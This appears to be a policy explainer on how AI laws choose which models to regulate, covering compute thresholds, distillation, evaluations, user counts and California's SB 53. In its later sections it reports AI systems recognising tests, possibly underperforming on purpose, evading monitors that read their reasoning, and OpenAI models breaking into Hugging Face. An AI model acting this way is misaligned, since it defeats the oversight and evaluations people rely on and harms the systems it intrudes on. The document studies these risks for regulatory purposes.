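In distillation, a large "teacher" model processes text and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce its outputs. These outputs can be finished answers or, more usefully, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student learns more from each example than it would from the text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

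Three pieces of computation went into such a student: its own training, the teacher's work in producing the outputs, and the teacher's original training. Take a hypothetical teacher with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a student with 100 billion parameters that learns from the teacher's outputs on 10 trillion tokens:

- student's training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24
- teacher's outputs: 2 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^25
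- teacher's training: 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26

| What the count includes | Total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| All three | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The student is the same model in every row, but the counting rule determines which laws apply to it. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, so the middle row probably matches its method. The Frontier Model Forum brief has no rule for distillation.

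Counting none of the teacher's training compute makes the student look much weaker than it is, but counting all of it would put even a tiny student that runs on a phone above 10^26 operations. Ten students of one teacher would each be assigned the same 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A developer that trained its student on another company's model might not know how much compute to add.

Synthetic data raises similar difficulties on a smaller scale. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took compute equal to about a quarter of the budget for the main training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if the data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count any of this compute, because the data may be indistinguishable from other public text. Two developers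 could therefore train identical models on identical data and report different totals, depending on whether the data was public.

The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts during reasoning training. Epoch AI and its co-authors consider this a serious gap, noting that OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The early counting rules settled many details for a simpler kind of training, but the disputed items are now among the larger ones to count.

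### What a different number could repair

Epoch AI and its co-authors write that governments could account for greater efficiency in ordinary training by updating their thresholds from time to time, if that were the only change. They doubt that this is enough, because the other changes alter what a given number of operations means.

| Weakness | Would a higher or lower number help? | What else a law could use |
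|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of model | Yes, with a separate number for each kind | A rule for models that combine several kinds |
| Growing efficiency | Yes, if lawmakers keep changing it | Tests of ability, once the number becomes too low to be practical |
| Release and use | No | Figures on users and types of use |
| Shift to inference | Only in part, by covering models with less training | Tests that allow tools and long reasoning |
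| Distillation and synthetic data | Only in part, by covering more students | Clearer counting rules, or tests of the student itself |

A threshold low enough to include the most efficient models will also include many weak ones that used the same compute badly, since some models are 40 times more efficient than others. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as compute requirements fall, developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough, control through compute would probably become unworkable.

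Efficiency gains don't always call for a lower threshold. Erben and colleagues advise against using compute to track a fixed level of ability over time. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as the leading developers use more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the largest models. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 2.5 × 10^27 if it kept pace with the largest models, but 1.6 × 10^25, about 160 times lower, if it tracked a fixed level of ability at Tadepalli's rate. Lawmakers have to decide which of the two they want the threshold to track before they can say whether 10^26 has become too high or too low.

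## Why does the report keep compute only as an initial filter?

Bommasani and colleagues say that cost-level thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". They are more guarded about what to do instead, writing that if "training compute thresholds are used at all", they "may function best when ...", an easy way to find developers that may deserve a closer look. This wording leaves lawmakers free to do without a compute threshold and doesn't promise that the filter will work. They still consider compute perhaps the most attractive of the cost-level measures.

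A law could therefore follow this advice with or without a compute threshold, but it could not use compute alone to decide which developers carry heavy duties. The five weaknesses of compute explain why it can't be the only test, while the reason to keep it at all comes from how a two-stage test works.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 companies develop AI models and 10 of them are building something dangerous. The regulator can tell which ones are dangerous only by examining them closely, which takes months of specialist work. So it first applies a compute threshold, and 12 companies exceed it.

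| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The regulator now has 12 companies to examine instead of 100, and two in three of them are dangerous, compared with one in ten overall. If the examination is accurate, it clears the 4 harmless companies, which lose only the time and money they spent on it.

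Closer examination can rule out harmless companies that pass the filter, but nobody examines the 2 dangerous companies below the threshold, so nobody discovers that the filter missed them. The regulator can therefore find at most 8 of the 10 dangerous companies, or about 7 if the examination recognises only 90 percent of those it covers (0.9 × 8 = 7.2).

### Where to set the line, and what to attach to it

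A filter should have a lower threshold than a rule based on compute alone, because only one kind of mistake can be corrected later. Suppose the regulator lowers the threshold until 30 companies are above it, including all 10 dangerous ones. It must examine 18 more companies to find 2 more dangerous ones, or 9 for each. That is worthwhile if the damage from missing a dangerous company is more than nine times the cost of putting one more company through the process.

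The burden of that process depends on what companies above the threshold must do. If they only have to notify the regulator and test their models, including a few extra companies adds little burden. If they must also pay for yearly audits and build in a shutdown capability before anyone has looked at their models, each extra company adds much more, and the same calculation supports a higher threshold.

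Heim and Koessler reach the same two rules without the arithmetic. Duties triggered by a crude proxy should be less burdensome and less final than those triggered by a precise one, and, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Their one exception is that a law may attach heavier requirements directly to a threshold so high that it affects only a few companies with ample resources. A threshold that high spares most harmless developers, but it also leaves more dangerous ones unexamined.

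Lowering the threshold helps only if the missed companies are just below it. A specialised biology model might use a hundredth of the compute of a leading language model, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless models. A law needs another way to cover such models, like the European Commission's power to classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk.

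### The case for compute as the first screen

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute goes with fewer errors in predicting text, fewer errors with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

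The California Report on Frontier AI Policy still keeps compute for the first stage because it is available early and easy to calculate. Environmental regulators also start with a simple measurement. In its ecological risk assessments, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a thorough assessment.

Heim and Koessler also consider compute thresholds hard to evade. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but training the same design with less compute produces a worse model. They admit that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but classify this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters for judging a developer's motives, but it makes little difference to a regulator, because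 an equally capable model falls below the threshold either way.

A developer knows before training that its model will cross the threshold, but the tests that could clear the model come months later, and someone could steal it in the meantime. Heim and Koessler therefore accept precautions such as strong cybersecurity at this stage, provided that companies can later drop them. They point to Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act, which lets a provider above the European threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In the invented example, a provision like this would free the 4 harmless companies from the precautions.

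The 2 missed companies would still be subject to other laws. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They think rules against hiring discrimination should depend on how an employer uses a system, while copyright and privacy rules should apply to every general-purpose model. Tort and criminal law should also apply regardless of compute. These laws offer limited protection against a catastrophic risk, since courts mostly act after the harm.

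### The case against relying on it

Two months after Heim and Koessler's paper first appeared, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called the existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which based its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* on her essay. Cohere had a commercial interest in the rules, but that is no reason to dismiss the evidence.

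Part of that evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. The language model Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. These comparisons are based on parameters, not compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. They fit the later finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute is a poor guide to the performance of most models. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute was a good guide to the performance of the best models, which a threshold at the frontier is meant to find.

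Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can forecast fairly well how additional compute will improve a model's prediction of text, but not what the model will then be able to do. Many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities are exceptions, such as writing code, which has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. For most others, nobody can say how much compute makes a model dangerous. Lawmakers who guess too low will subject too many models to scrutiny, and Hooker warns that a threshold set too high becomes "decorative".

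She also argues that fixed limits suit stable quantities. A legal limit for blood alcohol can stay the same for decades because human bodies do not change much, whereas the relation between compute and performance changes every year. She instead proposes a relative threshold, under which regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. General-purpose models would be compared with each other, and specialised models with others of the same type. The European Union defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the threshold moves with the median.

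In a later version of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant challenges, but that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds can and should do and described the existing rules inaccurately. This criticism is only partly fair. Hooker did write that models above the thresholds faced additional reporting and scrutiny, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Describing the threshold as a filter also doesn't answer her warning about capable small models that fall below it, because a later stage can't catch models the filter has missed.

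Hooker's own proposal has a timing problem. Benchmark scores exist only after training, and a developer cannot know whether its model is in the top tenth until other developers have reported their scores. A regulator could use an index to help choose which finished models to audit, but not to require a company to secure a model before training it. A rule that always selects the top 10 percent would also select 10 out of 100 companies whether 2 or 30 of them were dangerous. Hooker regards a predictable number of cases as an advantage because it would help new government institutes build expertise.

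Both sides agree that compute alone should not determine how the law treats a model, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide, on its own, which models to examine.

### What the cited sources support

Bommasani and colleagues quote with approval the statement that a single metric is inadequate. It comes from *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), a paper by the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which is separate from California's working group. Alondra Nelson is the first of the paper's 23 authors. The paper gives the example of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that took far less compute to train than many prominent language models but still carries risks that regulators should not overlook.

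The AI Policy and Governance Working Group also distinguishes two roles for evaluations. A law can require an evaluation when a model crosses a compute threshold, or it can use the result of an evaluation as a threshold for further duties. A two-stage law would do both, requiring an evaluation of any model that crosses the compute threshold and using the result to determine what the developer has to do next.

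Bommasani and colleagues cite four works for their conclusion that compute works best as an initial filter: the paper by Nelson and her co-authors, Heim and Koessler's paper, Hooker's essay and Bommasani's own 2023 essay. Only Heim and Koessler argue fully for compute as a first screen. Hooker would keep it, at most, as one part of an index. Nelson and her co-authors write that thresholds can help to filter models, but in a passage about evaluation results, and Bommasani preferred demonstrated impact in his essay. He was also one of Nelson's co-authors, so the four works are not entirely independent. Together they strongly support the advice against using compute alone, but give weaker support to the claim that it works best as a filter.

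### Later replies

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the news site Transformer, makes a simpler case for compute thresholds. It concedes that some small models beat larger ones, but argues that regulators should use compute to find the most advanced language models because those had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-4 was the current model at the time, and GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, has since broken the pattern at least once.

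*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts the argument for an initial filter but questions how long a fixed one will stay manageable. It forecasts a median of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25, with the number growing faster each year. A regulator could probably read 81 notifications, but examining 81 models thoroughly would take much more work. If it lacked the staff, developers of harmless models would wait longer to release them, and dangerous models would go unexamined for longer.

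Two years after Hooker's essay, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated her objection, describing it as a continuing structural problem. It added that fine-tuning needs very little compute, so a company could considerably change the behaviour of someone else's open-weight model without coming near a threshold. If the law counted only that company's own computing operations, the filter would miss it.

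### What the public comments said

The feedback form for the March 2025 draft was open for three weeks, until 8 April. It contained five optional, open-ended questions, none specifically about compute, but many of the more than 60 submissions raised the subject. According to Bommasani and colleagues, everyone who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged "significant flaws". Some respondents still considered the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the working group to dismiss them more firmly as a poor guide to risk. Respondents agreed more widely that thresholds of any kind must change over time.

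The working group's summary of the comments suggests that even the respondents who supported compute thresholds saw compute as a flawed tool worth keeping. It does not show that all 60 or more respondents criticised the thresholds, since many may have written about other subjects. The working group published neither the individual comments nor a count of each side.

Some respondents published their submissions themselves. The most detailed on this subject is *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), which two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, wrote in their own names. They called compute an "excellent initial filter" and recommended following it with capability tests, which they argued track risk better and will become outdated less quickly.

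They also answered the objection that developers are shifting computation from training to inference. They wrote that more inference improves results, but that for any fixed amount of it, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. This supports using training compute to rank models built by similar methods, but a model below a fixed threshold might still become dangerous with enough inference.

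Arnold and Bernardo asked the working group to add four criteria to its three practical tests:

- how closely a measure tracks the risk;
- how hard it is to evade;
- how clearly a developer can tell whether the law applies to it;
- how well the measure stays accurate as technology changes.

According to the report, compute does well on clarity because developers' compute totals usually fall far above or below the threshold. It does less well on flexibility, and capability tests track risk more closely than compute does.

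They also suggested ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. Legislators could exclude some groups, such as certain small businesses, or give them only some of the duties. They could write separate definitions for separate requirements. They could also create an exemption process, for instance for a model that has contributed to no serious risk after months of use. The law could require evidence that the model is safe or presume that it is, and it could let the developer, an outside certifier or the regulator decide. If developers certified themselves, the exemption would have the same problem as New York's hiring law, which let employers decide whether they were covered.

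All of these tools reduce the number of developers with duties, but none would find the two dangerous companies below the threshold in the example. To find such companies, Arnold and Bernardo relied on regular updates to the definition. They criticised SB 1047 for allowing no adjustment except for inflation, but this was true only of the bill's cost figure, not its compute threshold.

Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, summarised the staff's submissions and called compute thresholds "an effective tool to right-size AI policy". An earlier legal study, LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, raises the possibility that even without a formal threshold, courts and regulators applying existing law might treat training compute as a sign of a system's risk. If so, a threshold that a legislature chose only for screening could influence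 how a judge sees a developer.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, commented briefly on the subject, welcoming the draft's discussion of measures to complement compute and saying the question deserved further study. It also pointed out that developers increasingly improve their models through frequent small updates, which together can considerably change a model's abilities and risks. CDT was writing about when companies should publish information, but the point also applies to a filter, because a regulator that examines a model only once, when it crosses the threshold, may miss later changes.

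### From the draft to the final version

CDT's submission and Arnold and Bernardo's both described the March draft as suggesting that lawmakers combine compute with other measures. Arnold and Bernardo considered this one of the draft's most actionable points and asked for more detail. They also agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to thresholds based on developer size.

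The June version kept that position, but Bommasani and colleagues write that they strengthened their criticism of thresholds "based exclusively on training compute" and placed more emphasis on updating. Besides the remarks on efficiency and distillation, they added the problem of models derived from other models and noted that a model's impact depends on more than the number of people it reaches. Arnold and Bernardo had raised several of these points, but the working group did not attribute any change to a particular respondent, and others may have made the same suggestions.

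Neither camp in the consultation got everything it wanted. Respondents who wanted a firmer dismissal of compute got sharper criticism, but the final version kept compute as a possible filter. Arnold and Bernardo got the filter, but the final version does not pair it specifically with capability tests, add their four additions to its list of three practical tests, or describe an exemption process. A legislature that adopted the filter would have to decide for itself how to release a harmless developer above the threshold from its duties.

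## Can risk evaluations and downstream impact serve as thresholds?

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed downstream impact "promising" because each directly matches an aim of safety law. To discourage misuse, a regulator can test how well a model carries out cyberattacks or produces child sexual abuse material. To limit harm from wide deployment, it can look at what organisations use the model for, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives benefits.

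The report gives no formula or weights for combining these measures with compute, and no test score above which a model counts as dangerous. It says lawmakers should choose the combination and make sure they can later change both the threshold values and the measures. Bommasani and colleagues treat risk evaluation and downstream impact thresholds as unfinished, and write that policy can develop the infrastructure to make them "fully viable options".

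### When the results arrive

Evaluation results come too late to determine how a developer should secure a model during training, but they can determine what the developer must do before releasing it, if the tests are run far enough in advance.

That time can be short. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI, which had already used the model internally, released it four days later. A law that based duties on such results would need a minimum waiting period, and a separate rule if it were also to cover internal use.

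SecureBio's results also depended on which version it tested. An early version, with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about how to evade screening of dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused them from the start.

A legal threshold would therefore have to specify which version of the model is tested. Testing a model without safeguards shows what a thief could do with it, which suits a law about theft or open-weight release. For a law about access through a company's own service, it makes more sense to test the finished product, since that shows what an ordinary customer could do.

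### Which results to trust

Bommasani and colleagues leave open which evaluations are trustworthy enough to rely on. They say the American and British government institutes that test models before release may offer guidance, and companies' own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, may lead to an industry consensus. Some commenters on the March draft were less hopeful, describing outside evaluation as immature, with no agreed standards and poor access to the models.

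OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) applies a company framework of this kind. OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the conclusions quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, but only Astra met the "High" threshold for self-improvement.

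Risk evaluations have an advantage over compute thresholds. They distinguished between two models that OpenAI released together and identified the danger on which the models differed, so a law could set different duties for each. But OpenAI both wrote the evaluation thresholds and decided whether its own models met them.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of recognising when it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work, or perform below its real ability. The finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra did either, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. The two models performed about equally well on most tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Those results are weaker evidence that the models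 are equally aligned if GPT-6.2 Astra recognised more of the tests.

In some tests Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which makes those monitors a less reliable check for such behaviour. Based on a comparison of two models, Mowshowitz predicts that future versions will be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course.

### What METR found at Anthropic

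Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The company rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

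Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

That lack of confidence is a serious problem for a threshold, because a law that adds duties once the assessed risk rises above "low" works only if the assessment can detect the rise. If limited capability is the main reason to believe a model is safe, that reason also weakens as models improve.

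METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk from automated research and development, in which models take over research work and speed it up dangerously. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

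The next review was based on much better access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with that access, the evaluators could not give the definite yes or no that a legal threshold requires.

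Other outsiders could not easily check that judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Bommasani and colleagues considered evaluations easier to verify than compute because others could repeat them, but outsiders cannot repeat one that rests on confidential records.

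The tests also become too easy. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of R&D ability have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe a similar trend in METR's tests of public models, whose relevant capabilities were "getting harder to measure". A score written into a statute could become useless as a threshold within a few model generations.

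Measuring a model's tendencies is harder still. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on such tests. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes where each approach falls short.

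If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it the wrong tools, or it may have deliberately underperformed. Evaluations are therefore better evidence for putting a model under a law than for exempting one. A trigger that first selects models by compute and then uses evaluations to exempt the harmless ones relies on the weaker evidence.

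### Counting users and uses

A threshold based on downstream impact could count the people who use a model, the businesses that pay for it, and the organisations that rely on it for important decisions. A company that runs the model on its own servers has records of the first two, but to count the organisations that rely on it, the company must find out what its customers do with the answers.

Large companies already publish some user numbers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Both figures are far above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, though that law counts only users in the EU.

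These figures would be of limited use for a threshold on models. One is weekly and the other monthly, and both describe a company's products, which may run on several models. They also don't show what people use the models for. If a recruitment agency screens a million applicants through one business account, the applicants aren't counted as users.

Developers of open-weight models may not have even these numbers, because people run the models on their own computers. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a single copy may serve thousands of employees or go unused, and people can share modified versions.

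Bommasani and colleagues say such cases may need "other mechanisms for market monitoring", but they don't design one. Their separate proposal for reporting harmful incidents could help. It would require developers to report incidents and invite users to do so, and users may know about an open model's effects when its developer does not. But it would record harm, not use, and some harm would go unreported. They cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

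A state could instead ask the organisations that use the models to report that use. California already does this within its own government. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an existing law that requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. Such an inventory can include open-weight models, because the agency knows what it runs. Extending it to private employers and landlords would produce better evidence of high-stakes use than a count of accounts, but it would put the burden of reporting on thousands of businesses that never trained a model.

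### How the EU combines its measures

The report's example of a law with several measures is the EU AI Act. For models below its default threshold of 10^25 operations, the European Commission can consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Bommasani and colleagues list:

- the number of parameters and the size of the dataset;
- the estimated cost, time and energy of training;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities;
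- its reach in the European market, as shown by at least 10,000 registered business users or by the number of registered end users.

A developer can compare a model's compute total with 10^25 and know whether it exceeds the threshold. The other Annex XIII criteria guide a decision by the Commission, so reaching 10,000 business customers does not automatically put a model in the class. This discretion lets the Commission respond to kinds of risk that the drafters did not foresee, but it makes the outcome harder for a developer to predict.

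The criterion for reach also counts registered users. An open-weight model that people download without registering could be widely used but have few registered users. The Commission might learn of such a model through an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The EU has had little time to apply this design. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties took effect, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

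The Commission has little capacity to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced further criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

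In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Act scientific panel held its second regular meeting, and the first in person, on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

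These early steps provide little evidence of how well the Annex XIII criteria work. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceed 10^25 operations, so the Commission did not need user numbers or an alert to reach these companies. The criteria will face a harder test when a model below the threshold proves dangerous or becomes very widely used.

### Three ways to combine measures

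A legislature that wants to use compute, evaluations and impact together has to decide how to combine them. It could cover only models that exceed all three thresholds, or any model that exceeds at least one. It could also start with compute and evaluate only the models above that threshold. The EU's design is closest to covering any model that exceeds at least one threshold, except that the Commission has to decide whether a model qualifies on criteria other than compute.

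The table shows how each rule would treat five imaginary models. "Covered" means that the developer bears the law's full duties.

| Model | All required | Any one suffices | Compute first, evaluation second |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compute, dangerous, few users | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Low compute, dangerous, few users | Missed | Covered, but only if someone tests it | Missed |
| Low compute, harmless in tests, used by thousands of employers | Missed | Covered | Missed |
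| High compute, dangerous, but tests fail to show it, few users | Missed | Covered | Examined, then missed |
| High compute, harmless, few users | Rightly left out | Covered needlessly | Examined, then rightly left out |

A law that covers only models meeting all three measures won't cover a dangerous model until it has many users, which is too late if the law is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. SB 1047 likewise required a model to meet both of its conditions.

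The "any one" rule misses the fewest dangerous models but also covers the largest number of harmless ones. It covers a small dangerous model only if someone evaluates it, and the developer doesn't have to, because the model falls below the compute threshold. To catch such models, the law would have to require every developer to do some testing or rely on tips, like the alerts from the EU's panel.

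Starting with compute solves that problem for large models, because crossing the first threshold can create the duty to test. But it leaves out small models, however dangerous or popular, and does not account for downstream impact unless lawmakers add a separate way to cover widely used models.

To illustrate the size of the trade-off with hypothetical figures, suppose that each measure identifies 80 percent of dangerous developers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and that the measures' errors are independent.

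| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| All three required | 0.8^3 ≈ 51% | 0.05^3 ≈ 0.01% |
| Any one suffices | 1 − 0.2^3 ≈ 99% | 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14% |
| Compute first, evaluation second | 0.8^2 = 64% | 0.05^2 = 0.25% |

Real measures would not be independent. Models with little training compute tend to do worse on capability tests and to have fewer users, so the measures would often miss the same developers. The "any one" rule would then cover fewer than 99 percent of the dangerous developers, and the other two rules would cover more than the table shows.

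The best choice depends on how heavy the duty is, as does the best height for a compute threshold. The "any one" rule suits a light duty such as notifying the regulator. A second stage is more useful for expensive duties, if the evaluation is good enough to clear developers.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 add

On 9 September 2026 California approved SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 53 requires risk assessments but doesn't use the results to decide which developers it covers, so the new laws could matter mainly for a future threshold based on assessment results.

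SB 813's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, said it "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's expert panel. This is partly fair, since the report recommended third-party assessment and the California State Senate describes requirements meant to ensure the new organisations have suitable expertise. But the framework is voluntary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

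The same article shows why rules on independence matter. To investigate the Hugging Face break-in, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free. The model belonged to the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. An evaluator that depends on the company it examines for money and tools may still do honest work, but a legal threshold would need a better guarantee of that.

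SB 813 and AB 1405 deal much more with who may evaluate a model than with which results should count. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards and criteria for assessments. The enacted law puts the Government Operations Agency in charge instead. AB 1405 may be useful if the legislature later requires audits. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's (2025) analysis of an earlier version of that bill describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute.

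California has begun to build the infrastructure for evaluation-based thresholds, but a developer with a worrying model can still decline to use it. In November 2026, after Newsom had ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, the state published recommendations that would close this gap. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. One of the expert advisers was Alondra Nelson, whose 2024 paper the working group had cited on the limits of a single metric.

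If the legislature adopts these proposals, mandatory testing would produce the results an evaluation threshold needs, though someone would still have to decide which scores matter. California has done much less to support a threshold based on downstream impact. SB 813 and AB 1405 concern evaluators and auditors, not the number of people or businesses that use a model. The recommendations would expand safety incident reporting, which can reveal some of the harm from a widely used model but not how widely people use it.

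## What trigger did SB 53 adopt, and how did the bill arrive at it?

SB 53 combines two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, to create two levels of duty. The bill had three other triggers before this one, all within about five months.

### From dollars to operations

The 27 March 2025 version of Wiener's bill contained only protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing power that cost at least $100 million. SB 1047 had combined a similar cost test with the threshold of 10^26 operations, but SB 53 at first used only the cost test.

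On 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its report, Wiener expanded the bill into a transparency law that required every "large developer" to publish a safety protocol, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A large developer was now anyone who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost or revenue.

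The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, reproduces the bill's reason for this number. According to the bill, the threshold matched the current frontier and captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". Compute was therefore a proxy for both how advanced a model was and how rich its developer was. The enacted law no longer contains this finding.

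Senator Scott Wiener said in a 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill applied only to a few well-resourced companies and their most advanced models. But under the bill's text, once one model had put a developer above the threshold, the duties extended to its other foundation models, however small. The developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but it had to explain why the model posed no material catastrophic risk.

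The July analysis also describes large developers as those with "access to" 10^26 operations per second. The bill instead covered developers that had trained a model, and it counted total operations rather than operations per second.

### The revenue test

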